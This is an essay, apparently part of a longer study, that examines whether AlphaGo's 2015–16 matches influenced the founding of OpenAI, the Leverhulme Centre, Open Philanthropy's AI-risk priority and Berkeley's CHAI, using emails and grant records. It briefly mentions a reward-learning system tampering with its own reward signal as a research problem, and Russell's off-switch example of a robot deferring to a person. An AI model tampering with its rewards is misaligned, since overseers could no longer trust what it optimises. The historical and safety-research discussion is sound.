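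Six weeks after AlphaGo's secret match, OpenAI's planned funding grew tenfold from $100 million. Musk gave two reasons at the time. He had just had a "great call" with Brockman and was "super impressed" with the team, and he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Either reason is enough to explain the increase without the match, despite the suggestive timing.

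The $1 billion is also less dramatic than it looks, because it was a figure for the announcement, and Musk was discussing how to win over the public in the same exchange. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and by Roytburg's account Musk gave at least $38 million before he left. The June plan needed money from the start, and Altman was already asking for nine-figure sums in October.

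In the same 2015 email exchange, Musk proposed naming the new laboratory "Freemind", to suggest digital intelligence freely available to all. He called this the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", after the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. His complaint was about who would control the technology, and he did not mention how quickly DeepMind was advancing.

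### When Go comes into the correspondence

Go does not come up in the founders' published emails from 2015, or in an exchange on 2 January 2016, after AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui but before its disclosure. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers had warned Musk that releasing AI research openly could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied by discussing the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, and thought it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He did not mention DeepMind's progress, though it would have been natural to do so if the Fan Hui result had alarmed him, at least if the recipients already knew of it.

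The tone changed after the result became public on 27 January 2016. On 19 February, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. On 22 February, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress". He wrote "Let's go higher" to urge OpenAI to raise its offers to new researchers.

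He did not name AlphaGo, but it was the most conspicuous thing DeepMind had done that winter and was probably on his mind. The Fan Hui match may therefore have added to the urgency at OpenAI, and perhaps raised salaries, ten weeks after the laboratory began recruiting. The timing of his alarm is also slight evidence against a leak. If Musk had known about the match in November, he might have expressed that alarm then, when he was writing to Altman about DeepMind anyway.

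Sutskever took a calmer view, replying to Musk on 19 February that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. The unsolved problems he listed included learning without labelled examples and applying what a system has learned in one area to another. He had worked on AlphaGo's networks, but the result had evidently not convinced him that general AI was close.

Hassabis had expressed a similar view soon after the match, describing the complete form of AI as "many decades away" in the October interview with De Toffoli. So even a founder who had learned the secret from someone at DeepMind might not have taken it as a warning.

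After the Lee Sedol match, Musk had two good opportunities to connect OpenAI with AlphaGo but used neither. On 21 March, six days after the last game in Seoul, he approved Brockman's answers to a fact-checker from *Wired*. One answer explained why OpenAI wanted AI in many hands, but none mentioned Go. On 27 April he replied to questions for a *New York Times* interview. He wrote that AI was a double-edged sword and that people should make sure no single company or person controlled it: "That is why we created OpenAI." His recent example of AI going wrong was Microsoft's chatbot, which had turned offensive within hours of its release that March.

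AlphaGo seems to first appear by name in the published emails on 12 July 2017, in a message from Sutskever to Musk and Brockman about computing power. He estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from another part of Google for AlphaGo, and used the estimate to show how much hardware OpenAI would need.

### Fear of DeepMind without AlphaGo

Musk worried about DeepMind for years. In December 2016 he wrote that it was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks). They shared that fear, so they did not want Musk to have absolute control either. The Verge (2026) described Hassabis as someone Musk and other OpenAI leaders constantly feared.

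DeepMind frightened its rivals in 2015 for reasons that did not depend on Go. It had Google's money and computers, it had hired many of the best researchers, and its founders openly intended to build general AI. Its program that learned to play old video games had already appeared in *Nature* that February. The argument in Altman's email of 25 May depends on Google, which owned DeepMind, but makes sense without AlphaGo.

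AlphaGo could have strengthened this fear in someone who heard about it early. It might have influenced OpenAI's founding only through Sutskever, who probably knew the result and may have considered it when deciding to leave Google. He made that decision after the match, and OpenAI badly wanted to recruit him. But he doesn't give AlphaGo as a reason in any of the emails, and he had years of other experience of what neural networks could do.

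### The Leverhulme Trust's competition

The Leverhulme Centre began with a general offer of research funding. On 10 December 2014, 299 days before the first Fan Hui game, the Leverhulme Trust announced that it would fund new research centres with up to £10 million each over ten years. The trustees did not specify AI or any other subject, but they wanted "disruptive" thinking on a topic of importance to contemporary societies. Each UK university could make only one bid as the lead applicant. The competition was open by the time the Trust published its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015).

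The limit of one bid made universities hold competitions of their own. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), by a research officer at one of them, describes how this worked:

1. The officer advertised the scheme and gave academics a month and a half to submit a three-page outline.
2. Ten groups did so.
3. A panel from across the university chose one, although comparing them was like comparing "apples and pears".
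4. The officer sent one letter of congratulation and nine of condolence, and began helping the winners to turn their outline into a full bid.

The article first appeared on 17 March 2015, so that university had picked its candidate by then. Cambridge may have had a different timetable, but it was entering the same competition under the same rules. It would have had to choose the AI proposal over its academics' other suggestions, write the application, and leave the Trust enough time to compare it with bids from other universities. If the proposal had been conceived after the Fan Hui match, there would have been less than eight weeks for all of this before the announcement, which is hardly credible for a ten-year grant.

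CSER prepared the proposal with another Cambridge body, the interdisciplinary Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). Huw Price, the new centre's director, said that a proposal combining four universities and so many disciplines would have been impossible without CRASSH. Cambridge's partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Part of the Leverhulme money was to fund the work at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell.

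Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the centre would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda" from FLI's conference that January and on earlier work at FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He also thanked Musk for his separate $10 million gift, which had "helped massively boost this field". The proposal went beyond CSER's work on catastrophic risk to include autonomous weapons and the philosophical questions that machine intelligence might raise. All of these influences predate the match.

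In the announcement from the University of Cambridge (2015), Zoubin Ghahramani, the Cambridge engineer who became deputy director, said that machines had reached near-human ability at many cognitive tasks, such as recognising images, translating languages and driving cars. His examples did not include Go. As with OpenAI's announcement, this omission is only weak evidence, but the organisers clearly had plenty of other progress to point to.

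### The award, the announcement and the opening

| Step | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trust announces the competition | 10 December 2014 | 299 days before the first Fan Hui game |
| Universities choose and prepare their bids | From early 2015 | Almost certainly before the Fan Hui match |
| Trustees make the award | By 3 December 2015, probably in November | Between the Fan Hui match and disclosure |
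| Cambridge announces the centre | 3 December 2015 | 55 days after the last Fan Hui game |
| Centre opens | October 2016 | Seven months after the Lee Sedol match |
| Research posts due to begin | April 2017 | Thirteen months after the Lee Sedol match |

The exact day of the award is uncertain. In January 2016 the Leverhulme Trust (2016) reported that its board had distributed £70 million at its last meeting of 2015, and listed the Cambridge centre first among the large awards announced at that time, but it did not date the meeting. A year earlier, its director, Gordon Marshall, had written of grants from "the November meeting". If the trustees kept to the same calendar, they voted on the Cambridge proposal in November 2015, about three to seven weeks after Fan Hui's last game.

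The people at Cambridge decided to apply for the grant before AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, but the trustees probably decided to award it afterwards, when only insiders knew the result.

The Trust issued its call nearly two years before the Leverhulme Centre opened in October 2016, and the announcement came about ten months before the opening. Someone relying on the opening date alone could count both AlphaGo matches as possible causes and see the centre as a response to them, because AlphaGo had been widely known for months by then.

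Recruitment explains the delay. When the grant came through, the centre had no executive director or research staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that finding a director was the first priority, and hoped to have one in place by October. About ten research posts would follow, most of them from April 2017. Recruiting for a large academic centre can easily take a year, regardless of the AlphaGo matches.

The centre's "launch" in December 2015 and its opening in October 2016 were separate events. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), published on 4 December, reported that the centre had "launched this week". If a chronology listed this as the opening date, it would seem to contradict a source that gives October 2016.

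### Could a leak have influenced the trustees?

Hassabis had ties to Cambridge. He had studied there, and in February 2015 he told an audience in the city that Go would soon fall to AI. That October he told De Toffoli he was giving a lot of money to his "old university", but did not say which of his universities he meant. Price and Russell had been at the Puerto Rico conference, which all three DeepMind founders helped organise. Any of these contacts might have led to a conversation about Go.

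Even so, a conversation in October or November would have come too late to affect the proposal. The news could have influenced the founding only if it had reached a trustee, or an expert advising the trustees, and led the trustees to choose a centre they would otherwise have rejected. There is no sign that this happened. It remains a small possibility, which minutes or referees' reports could confirm or rule out.

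The Leverhulme Trust funded four centres in this first round. Alongside the AI centre at Cambridge, it chose centres for forensic science at Dundee, the design of functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The trustees were evidently looking for ambitious proposals in any field, and AI fitted their wish to fund something that barely existed elsewhere. Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute was a partner, called it a "fledgling field" when commenting on the award.

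News of the match could not have increased the grant. Cambridge received £10 million, the maximum the Leverhulme Trust had set in December 2014, before AlphaGo had played a professional.

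## Open Philanthropy's own record of why it chose AI risk

Open Philanthropy announced its AI priority on 29 April 2016, after both AlphaGo matches, so its date allows for an AlphaGo effect, unlike those of OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre. Open Philanthropy also documented its thinking unusually well. It began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and its staff published regular updates on which causes they were investigating and why. They wrote several of these updates before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so the matches could not have influenced what they wrote.

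### How Karnofsky lost his doubts

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, from supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They worried mainly about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI system goals that match human values. He found the subject fascinating but was not persuaded, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016, sets out his earlier reasoning. It went roughly like this:

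1. An important topic usually has a community of qualified experts.
2. Hardly any experts in AI endorsed MIRI's arguments.
3. The experts therefore probably had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to state them.

His guess at the missing counterargument was that people might build advanced AI as a "tool", which supplies information, before anyone built an "agent", which chooses actions to pursue a goal.

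He gave up the third step between 2013 and early 2015. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed to have little interest in AI risk, but he did not find that they had concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserves more study. They published notes of conversations held between February and April with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In June, more than fifteen months before the first Fan Hui game, Karnofsky wrote that AI risk was probably a neglected problem on which action would help, and that he hoped to make it a priority if so.

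Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He had skimmed it before publication, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the critics who were AI researchers used his argument about tools.

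The team had paused its investigation when it learned of FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. Howie Lempel attended as its representative, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the team. Karnofsky had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but their reports persuaded him otherwise, and by early 2015 he considered value alignment a real risk. The AlphaGo matches could not have influenced that conclusion, but they could have affected the later decision to make the risk a major priority.

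### The FLI grant and the September update

Karnofsky still had one worry after the conference, that other donors might leave little for Open Philanthropy to do. Elon Musk had just made his gift to FLI, and the book and the conference might have convinced others too. The staff decided to follow FLI's grants competition closely and see what went unfunded.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how Open Philanthropy decided the size of the grant. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an adviser who worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and they concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the review panel in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

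The grant also solved a practical problem for FLI, which had to spend Musk's contribution evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. FLI could not use the whole budget if it chose any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for the grant, gives a date about two months later. Its *Future of Life Institute* (2015) dates the award to August. The decision again preceded the paperwork, but both dates fall before the Fan Hui match.

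In the same month, Karnofsky and his colleagues published their cause report on AI risk. They thought it highly uncertain how quickly AI would progress from below human ability to above it. They gave the example of chess, where programs had taken decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. AlphaGo's improvement between its two matches would soon provide an example of faster progress.

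GiveWell's progress report of 17 September 2015 is the most useful document for dating the change. It appeared eighteen days before AlphaGo's first game against a professional, Fan Hui. GiveWell announced in the report that "we have raised the priority of this cause" since making the FLI grant. The staff explained that the field was changing quickly, with more interest and more projects, and might now need a full-time specialist. They had given AI more attention than planned, and admitted that they had spent too long on the FLI grant at the expense of their search for someone to work on biosecurity.

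GiveWell's page on the grant describes AI as a priority cause from March 2015, but the September update says the staff were still undecided in March about how to rank it. These accounts can both be right if AI was on a list of causes worth pursuing but had not been ranked. Even in September the staff wrote "if we do prioritize this area", so they had not yet made the commitment they announced the following April.

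### Daniel Dewey's appointment

By the September update, Open Philanthropy had a contractor, Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, where he was a research fellow, investigating possible work on AI risk in more depth. The staff thought he might become a programme officer. Open Philanthropy later noted that Dewey had helped run FLI's grants competition and so already knew many of the applicants and reviewers. His first task was to find out who was doing relevant research, who was paying for it, and which institutions were involved.

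Dewey became the permanent programme officer for AI risk at some point between the September 2015 update and 29 April 2016, a period that includes both matches and the disclosure date. AlphaGo could therefore have encouraged Open Philanthropy to make the job permanent, but Open Philanthropy had already started the trial before the Fan Hui match, to find out whether the cause needed a full-time person.

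### When the decision fell

In April, Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would be a major priority "based on our investigations over the last few months". He did not give a day for the decision. Four pieces of evidence narrow it down:

| Evidence | What it suggests about the decision |
|---|---|
| The September 2015 update uses the words "if we do prioritize this area" | Open Philanthropy had not decided by 17 September 2015 |
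| A later grant paper refers to "our decision earlier this year" | The decision dates from 1 January 2016 or afterwards |
| On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky describes a couple of months spent discussing the plans with researchers | A plan existed by about early March |
| The annual review announces the priority | Open Philanthropy had decided by 29 April 2016 |

A passing remark in Open Philanthropy's grant paper, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), supports dating the decision to 2016. But its author may have meant the announcement, in which case the decision could have been made in late 2015, before the disclosure date.

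The work that Karnofsky described in May included conversations with 25 of the 35 AI researchers his team had approached. The team had deliberately sought out sceptics, although a few prominent ones declined. It was also looking into grants and preparing the series of posts that would announce the priority. Exactly two months before 6 May was 6 March, three days before the first game in Seoul, but "the last couple of months" is too vague to date the work that precisely. Some of the conversations probably took place before the match and some after it.

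The conversations left the team slightly more positive about its plans. The plans must already have existed, but the staff could presumably still have changed them. The decision may therefore have had two stages, a provisional choice in the winter and a firmer one in April.

The delay of the 2016 annual review, announced in February, may also be relevant. Coefficient Giving lists the previous two reviews under 5 March 2014 and 12 March 2015. Open Philanthropy's index dates a post titled "Annual Review and Plan Will be Delayed" to 23 February 2016, 27 days after the disclosure date and 15 days before the first Lee Sedol game. The review came out seven weeks later in the year than the 2015 review.

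The delay is weak evidence that the plan was unfinished in late February, and weaker evidence that AlphaGo had upset it. An unfinished decision about AI might well have held up the review, because the review had to include how senior staff would spend the year. But it also covered every other cause, from farm animals to criminal justice, and the staff had been behind with their public writing for at least a year.

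Open Philanthropy probably made the decision between 1 January and 29 April 2016. That period includes both the disclosure of the Fan Hui match and the Lee Sedol match, so either match could have influenced the decision. The Fan Hui match is the more likely influence, because Open Philanthropy seems to have already had a plan to show people by about the time the Lee Sedol match began.

A timetable set in September 2015 also explains why the decision came so close to the matches. The staff had hoped to resolve the question of a full-time AI hire within six months, by about 17 March 2016, and they roughly kept to that schedule. They could not have known that the target date would fall two days after the last game in Seoul.

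### What Karnofsky wrote about Go

Karnofsky did discuss AlphaGo when he explained the new priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 May, includes a list of recent progress that Dewey had compiled. The entry on Go gives the scores of both matches and calls it "debatable" whether the performance should have been considered surprising, given the investment and hardware behind it. Karnofsky still considered AlphaGo another case in which deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) had helped a machine surpass top human players.

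Go was one of four entries:

- **Images:** the best team's error rate in an annual recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human.
- **Speech:** transcription errors on a standard set of recordings fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015.
- **Go:** AlphaGo's two victories.
- **New uses:** researchers were applying deep learning to many other tasks, including Atari games, translation and describing pictures.

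The advisers had chosen examples that they believed academic researchers found impressive, significant or surprising. They left out self-driving cars and IBM's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which might impress the public more. AlphaGo therefore had some importance to them. But without it, the other three examples would still support the same point, that one general method was succeeding at many different tasks.

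The point mattered because Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within twenty years. He used the term for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat in the same period.

Before turning to recent progress, Karnofsky also considered a survey of leading AI researchers and forecasts of when computers would match the processing power of the brain. The survey, which predated AlphaGo's matches, implied a 10% chance of broadly human-level AI by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). He gave it little weight because he thought the researchers had answered off the cuff. He also found the forecasts of little use.

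He relied more on detailed discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three researchers who were also his friends. They and three other young researchers were listing "core open problems", abilities that people have and AI still lacked. The list did not look especially long, some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. So a few breakthroughs might be enough, and the group's combined view pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

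Karnofsky also listed what could have led him to a lower figure. The main factors were more numerous and varied open problems, and lower probability estimates from his advisers. Surveys predicting a much later date, or computers clearly decades short of the brain's power, would have mattered less. He did not include a worse result at Go. The list is unusually good evidence about AlphaGo's role because he wrote it within two months of the last game in Seoul and was describing what would have changed his mind.

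Elsewhere in the essay he mentions Go only twice, once as an example of a task people associate with intuition and once to note that commentators had called AlphaGo's play creative. He does not use AlphaGo's improvement between October and March to revisit the cause report's question about how fast AI might overtake people.

### The account of September 2016

Four months later, Karnofsky explained at length how he had gone from sceptic to advocate. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 September, summarises his explanation. He credits his growing knowledge of the AI community, the reception of *Superintelligence*, the reports from Puerto Rico and various other factors. The full account does not mention AlphaGo either.

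He comes closest to mentioning AlphaGo in a passage on machine learning in the full account, which explains how his views changed between 2012 and 2015. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error, with rewards for success), and excitement about both had grown. Reinforcement learning made it seem easier to build an agent than a tool, which weakened his old objection. AlphaGo used both techniques, but the passage need not refer to it, because the excitement in those years had other sources, including DeepMind's work on Atari games.

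Those dates also limit what his omission of AlphaGo can show. Most of the account concerns whether the risk was real, a question he had settled by early 2015. He covers the 2016 decision in a few sentences, saying that the FLI grant, Dewey's survey and a change in his expectations about timing had made the cause more appealing. He could have left AlphaGo out because it did not matter to him, or because he described the 2016 decision only briefly.

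The biggest gap in the record is why and when his expectations changed. He writes that over the course of 2015 he "significantly changed" his mind about how soon to expect transformative AI, but does not say what prompted this or in which month it happened. The May essay gives arguments for the new view but does not describe how he reached it, and he acknowledged that it depended on "a large number of undocumented conversations". If he remembered the year correctly, he had changed his mind before the public heard of the Fan Hui match.

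A leak could resolve that difficulty. Karnofsky trusted his advisers partly because they were well enough connected to hear of important advances, and one of them might have heard a rumour about Go in the autumn. Nothing he or his colleagues published suggests this happened.

### How far to trust Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky was fairly candid about the limits of his memory. He qualified several of his early reactions with "as I recall", and could not say for certain why he had started to think harder about MIRI in 2011. The central part of his account doesn't depend on memory, because he quoted his own words from June 2014, and GiveWell's September 2015 update gives much the same sequence of investigation, pause, conference and grant. The August 2015 cause report already recommended Bostrom's book.

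No comparable record from the time covers the winter of 2015–16. Karnofsky gave his reasons in an announcement in May, and he mentioned that the posts belonged to a communications strategy his team had been working on. He also worried that exaggerated press coverage of AI risk would lead to premature regulation and make researchers hostile, so he had a reason to play down AlphaGo, the most famous AI story of the spring.

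Karnofsky also had a reason to play up AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. He needed to convince readers that AI might transform the world within twenty years, and most of them would recognise the example. Yet he told them that the victory might not have been much of a surprise. Since he had reasons both to play it up and to play it down, it seems fair to take his remark more or less at face value.

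Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor factor, but social influence is hard for anyone to judge in their own case. In May 2016 he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. By that year he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had joined the staff in 2015, and another colleague lived with MIRI's new director.

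If friends can shift a person's views without appearing among the stated reasons, so can an event they are all discussing. By the end of spring 2016, Karnofsky could have had a stronger sense that AI was moving fast and still have given only the arguments he could defend. His account is therefore good evidence of which reasons he endorsed, but weaker evidence against a small influence from something else.

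### Could AlphaGo have raised the size of the commitment?

In his essay of 6 May, Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably still have been a focus area without his view on the timing of transformative AI, but that this view was important to ranking it so highly. The cause's importance did not depend on AlphaGo. If the match had any effect, it was probably to make transformative AI seem closer.

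Between September 2015 and April 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly increased the staff time it allocated to AI. In September it was considering one full-time hire. By April Dewey had the job, and Karnofsky and Beckstead also planned to devote significant time to AI, which would leave them less time to choose other causes and improve the organisation's methods. Karnofsky called this a larger "bet" than on any other focus area that year, and said he would review it after about twelve months.

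Open Philanthropy's bet on AI risk was not mainly financial. It aimed to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2016) records a $100,000 grant for FLI's general running costs in March 2016, the month of the Lee Sedol match. The grant was less than a tenth of the one FLI had received the year before, and FLI's earlier work is enough to explain it without the match. Later in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about its research, and gave a much larger grant to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

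Open Philanthropy was giving away more money overall, so a rise in its AI spending would not by itself be evidence of AlphaGo's influence. On 17 November 2015, ten weeks before the disclosure date, Open Philanthropy asked in the title of a post whether it should be recommending more or larger grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts its 2016 grants for criminal justice, a cause unrelated to Go, at about $20 million, twice the minimum it had hoped for.

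The extra staff time also has explanations that do not involve AlphaGo. Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause had long been tractability, the chance that work done now would achieve anything. He changed his mind partly because of the shorter timescale and partly because researchers had told him about specific technical problems they could start on, such as how to ensure that a system that learns from rewards does not tamper with its own reward signal. The lack of "shovel-ready" projects then made staff time more important than money, since someone would have to find the researchers and help them develop proposals.

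OpenAI's launch may also have contributed to the decision. In early 2015 Karnofsky had feared that Musk's gift would leave no room for other donors. In May 2016 he observed that Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, and he knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. This change affected how much Open Philanthropy could add. He did not say that it had altered his decision, but he included it in his argument that the cause was neglected, and he did not mention AlphaGo in that part of the argument.

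AlphaGo's most plausible influence was through the advisers, who were discussing the open problems, and how soon researchers might solve them, in the months around the two matches. Karnofsky took their estimates seriously and said that a lower estimate from them would have changed his own. If AlphaGo had raised their estimates by a few points, his would probably have risen too, and he might have attributed the change simply to conversations with advisers. But these were specialists who could discount for the hardware DeepMind had used, as in the comment in Dewey's list, so any increase was probably modest.

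Drafts of the 2016 plan would be the best way to test whether AlphaGo affected how much staff time went to AI. If the staff had reserved Karnofsky's and Beckstead's time for AI before 27 January, AlphaGo could have influenced that decision only through a leak. If drafts up to the middle of March assigned only Dewey to AI, the case that AlphaGo affected the size of the commitment would be much stronger.

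## The grant that created the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years, nearly five times what it had given FLI in 2015, to launch Stuart Russell's centre, CHAI. Berkeley announced the launch on 29 August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). This was after both AlphaGo matches, so the date does not rule out the possibility that they influenced the grant. Open Philanthropy's grant paper is more useful because it records how much money the centre needed and where else Russell might have found it.

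Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Seven other researchers joined him as co-investigators or collaborators: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. They worked mainly on value alignment.

### What the centre depended on

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the grant came to $1.11 million a year, or between 56% and 74% of the first year's budget. He already had some money for his own research and his students:

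| Funder | Approximate amount | When arranged | Before the disclosure date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | $340,000 | 1 July 2015 | Yes, and before the Fan Hui match |
| Leverhulme Trust | $1.5 million over ten years | By 3 December 2015 | Yes, but probably after the Fan Hui match |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder | $280,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

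The Leverhulme money was Berkeley's share of the grant for the Cambridge centre, although the partners may have settled its exact size after the December announcement. DARPA could have made its award before or after the disclosure date.

These three sources total about $2.1 million, but the largest provided only $150,000 a year, and Russell had already allocated most of the money or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding. The budget figures support this claim, and Berkeley staff reviewed the paper before publication, though a funder has some reason to emphasise how badly a project needs its grant.

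Russell had one other large application in progress, for a National Science Foundation grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Competition for those grants was strong, and Open Philanthropy did not expect a decision until at least a few months after the final deadline in January 2017. It knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon. Without Open Philanthropy, Russell would probably have had to wait until at least 2017, and might not have had a centre at all.

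Without the Open Philanthropy grant, he would still have had a research programme. Earlier grants had paid for work on the same subject, and some of his students were already meeting weekly to discuss it. The grant therefore explains the centre's existence in 2016 and its size better than it explains why anyone at Berkeley was studying value alignment.

### One decision behind two foundings

Open Philanthropy had known Russell since its 2014 investigation of AI risk and had talked with him several times about supporting his work. But they began to discuss a new centre more concretely only after Open Philanthropy decided in early 2016 to make AI risk a major priority.

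The AlphaGo matches could have caused CHAI's founding mainly by influencing Open Philanthropy's priority, which led to the talks and then the grant. Because that priority is also on the list, CHAI's founding is a dependent case.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Open Philanthropy would not have made AI risk a major priority without AlphaGo. Suppose also that CHAI would not have existed without that priority, and that AlphaGo could not have affected CHAI in any other way. The middle column shows the result of wrongly treating these two outcomes as independent, each with a 20% chance.

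| Number of the two that AlphaGo caused | If independent | If CHAI depends on the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 80% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 0% |
| Both | 4% | 20% |
| At least one | 36% | 20% |

The average number of foundings that AlphaGo caused is 0.4 in both columns, whether or not the cases are independent. But treating the cases as independent raises the chance that AlphaGo caused at least one founding from 20% to 36%, without any new evidence about AlphaGo. Counting them as two separate cases in a list is the same mistake, since AlphaGo had only one decision to influence.

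Although both announcements came after Seoul, CHAI's appearance a few months after the first adds little to the case that AlphaGo influenced Open Philanthropy's choice of AI risk. Once Open Philanthropy had made that choice, a grant to Russell was likely whatever the reason for it. Its staff considered him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They also believed that successful attempts to build a new research field very commonly involved funding academic centres.

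CHAI may not have depended entirely on this priority. Open Philanthropy had helped fund FLI's grants in 2015, before it gave AI this priority, so it might have given Russell some money anyway. If there was an 80% chance that CHAI would not have been founded without the priority, the chance that AlphaGo caused CHAI by this route falls from 20% to 16% (0.2 × 0.8). Any further uncertain step would lower it again.

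### Russell's concern before AlphaGo

AlphaGo could also have affected CHAI independently of Open Philanthropy, by persuading Russell that the field needed a centre. The first edition of his textbook, published in the mid-1990s, had already ended with a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, though it reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell explains that by 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

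Russell tried out the argument that November on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and chose the invention of superintelligent AI. He repeated the idea on 19 April 2014 in an article about the film *Transcendence*, written with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. From then on, Russell writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to humanity. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) the following month described the article as a call for more research and listed Russell among CSER's advisers.

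Russell spent part of 2014 on sabbatical in Paris. He was on the metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. He tells the story in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). The idea left him wondering how a machine could know what people's experience was like or what they wanted from it.

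Russell found a possible answer a few months later, while talking to Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry. In 1998 Russell had developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what reward that person is pursuing. A household robot that sees its owner struggle out of bed every morning to grind beans and heat milk should conclude that the owner values coffee.

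The Paris story is a recollection from several years later, but there is good evidence that Russell was doing this work well before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), based on an interview that March, quotes him calling how a machine might learn human values "the question I'm working on right now". The article also credits him with drafting FLI's open letter and signing it first.

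*AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary of Russell's $342,727 FLI project. The plan centered on a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, based on game theory. The page dates from September 2016, but the summary describes research still to come, so it probably comes from the application, which was due by 17 May 2015.

In this version, a person and a robot play a game together. The person knows what she wants. The robot's goal is to satisfy her, but at first it is uncertain how. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach it.

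Russell's group used the same approach to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. In Quanta Magazine's example from 2020, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a person. It thinks the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks first, she can refuse a bad booking. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will accept 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts will be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 (0.6 × 30), compared with 10 for booking without asking, so the robot does better by leaving the decision to her.

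AlphaGo did not face this uncertainty, because its programmers could specify exactly what counts as winning at Go. Its victories showed how well a machine could pursue a goal but had little bearing on how to choose the right goal, the problem Russell wanted to solve.

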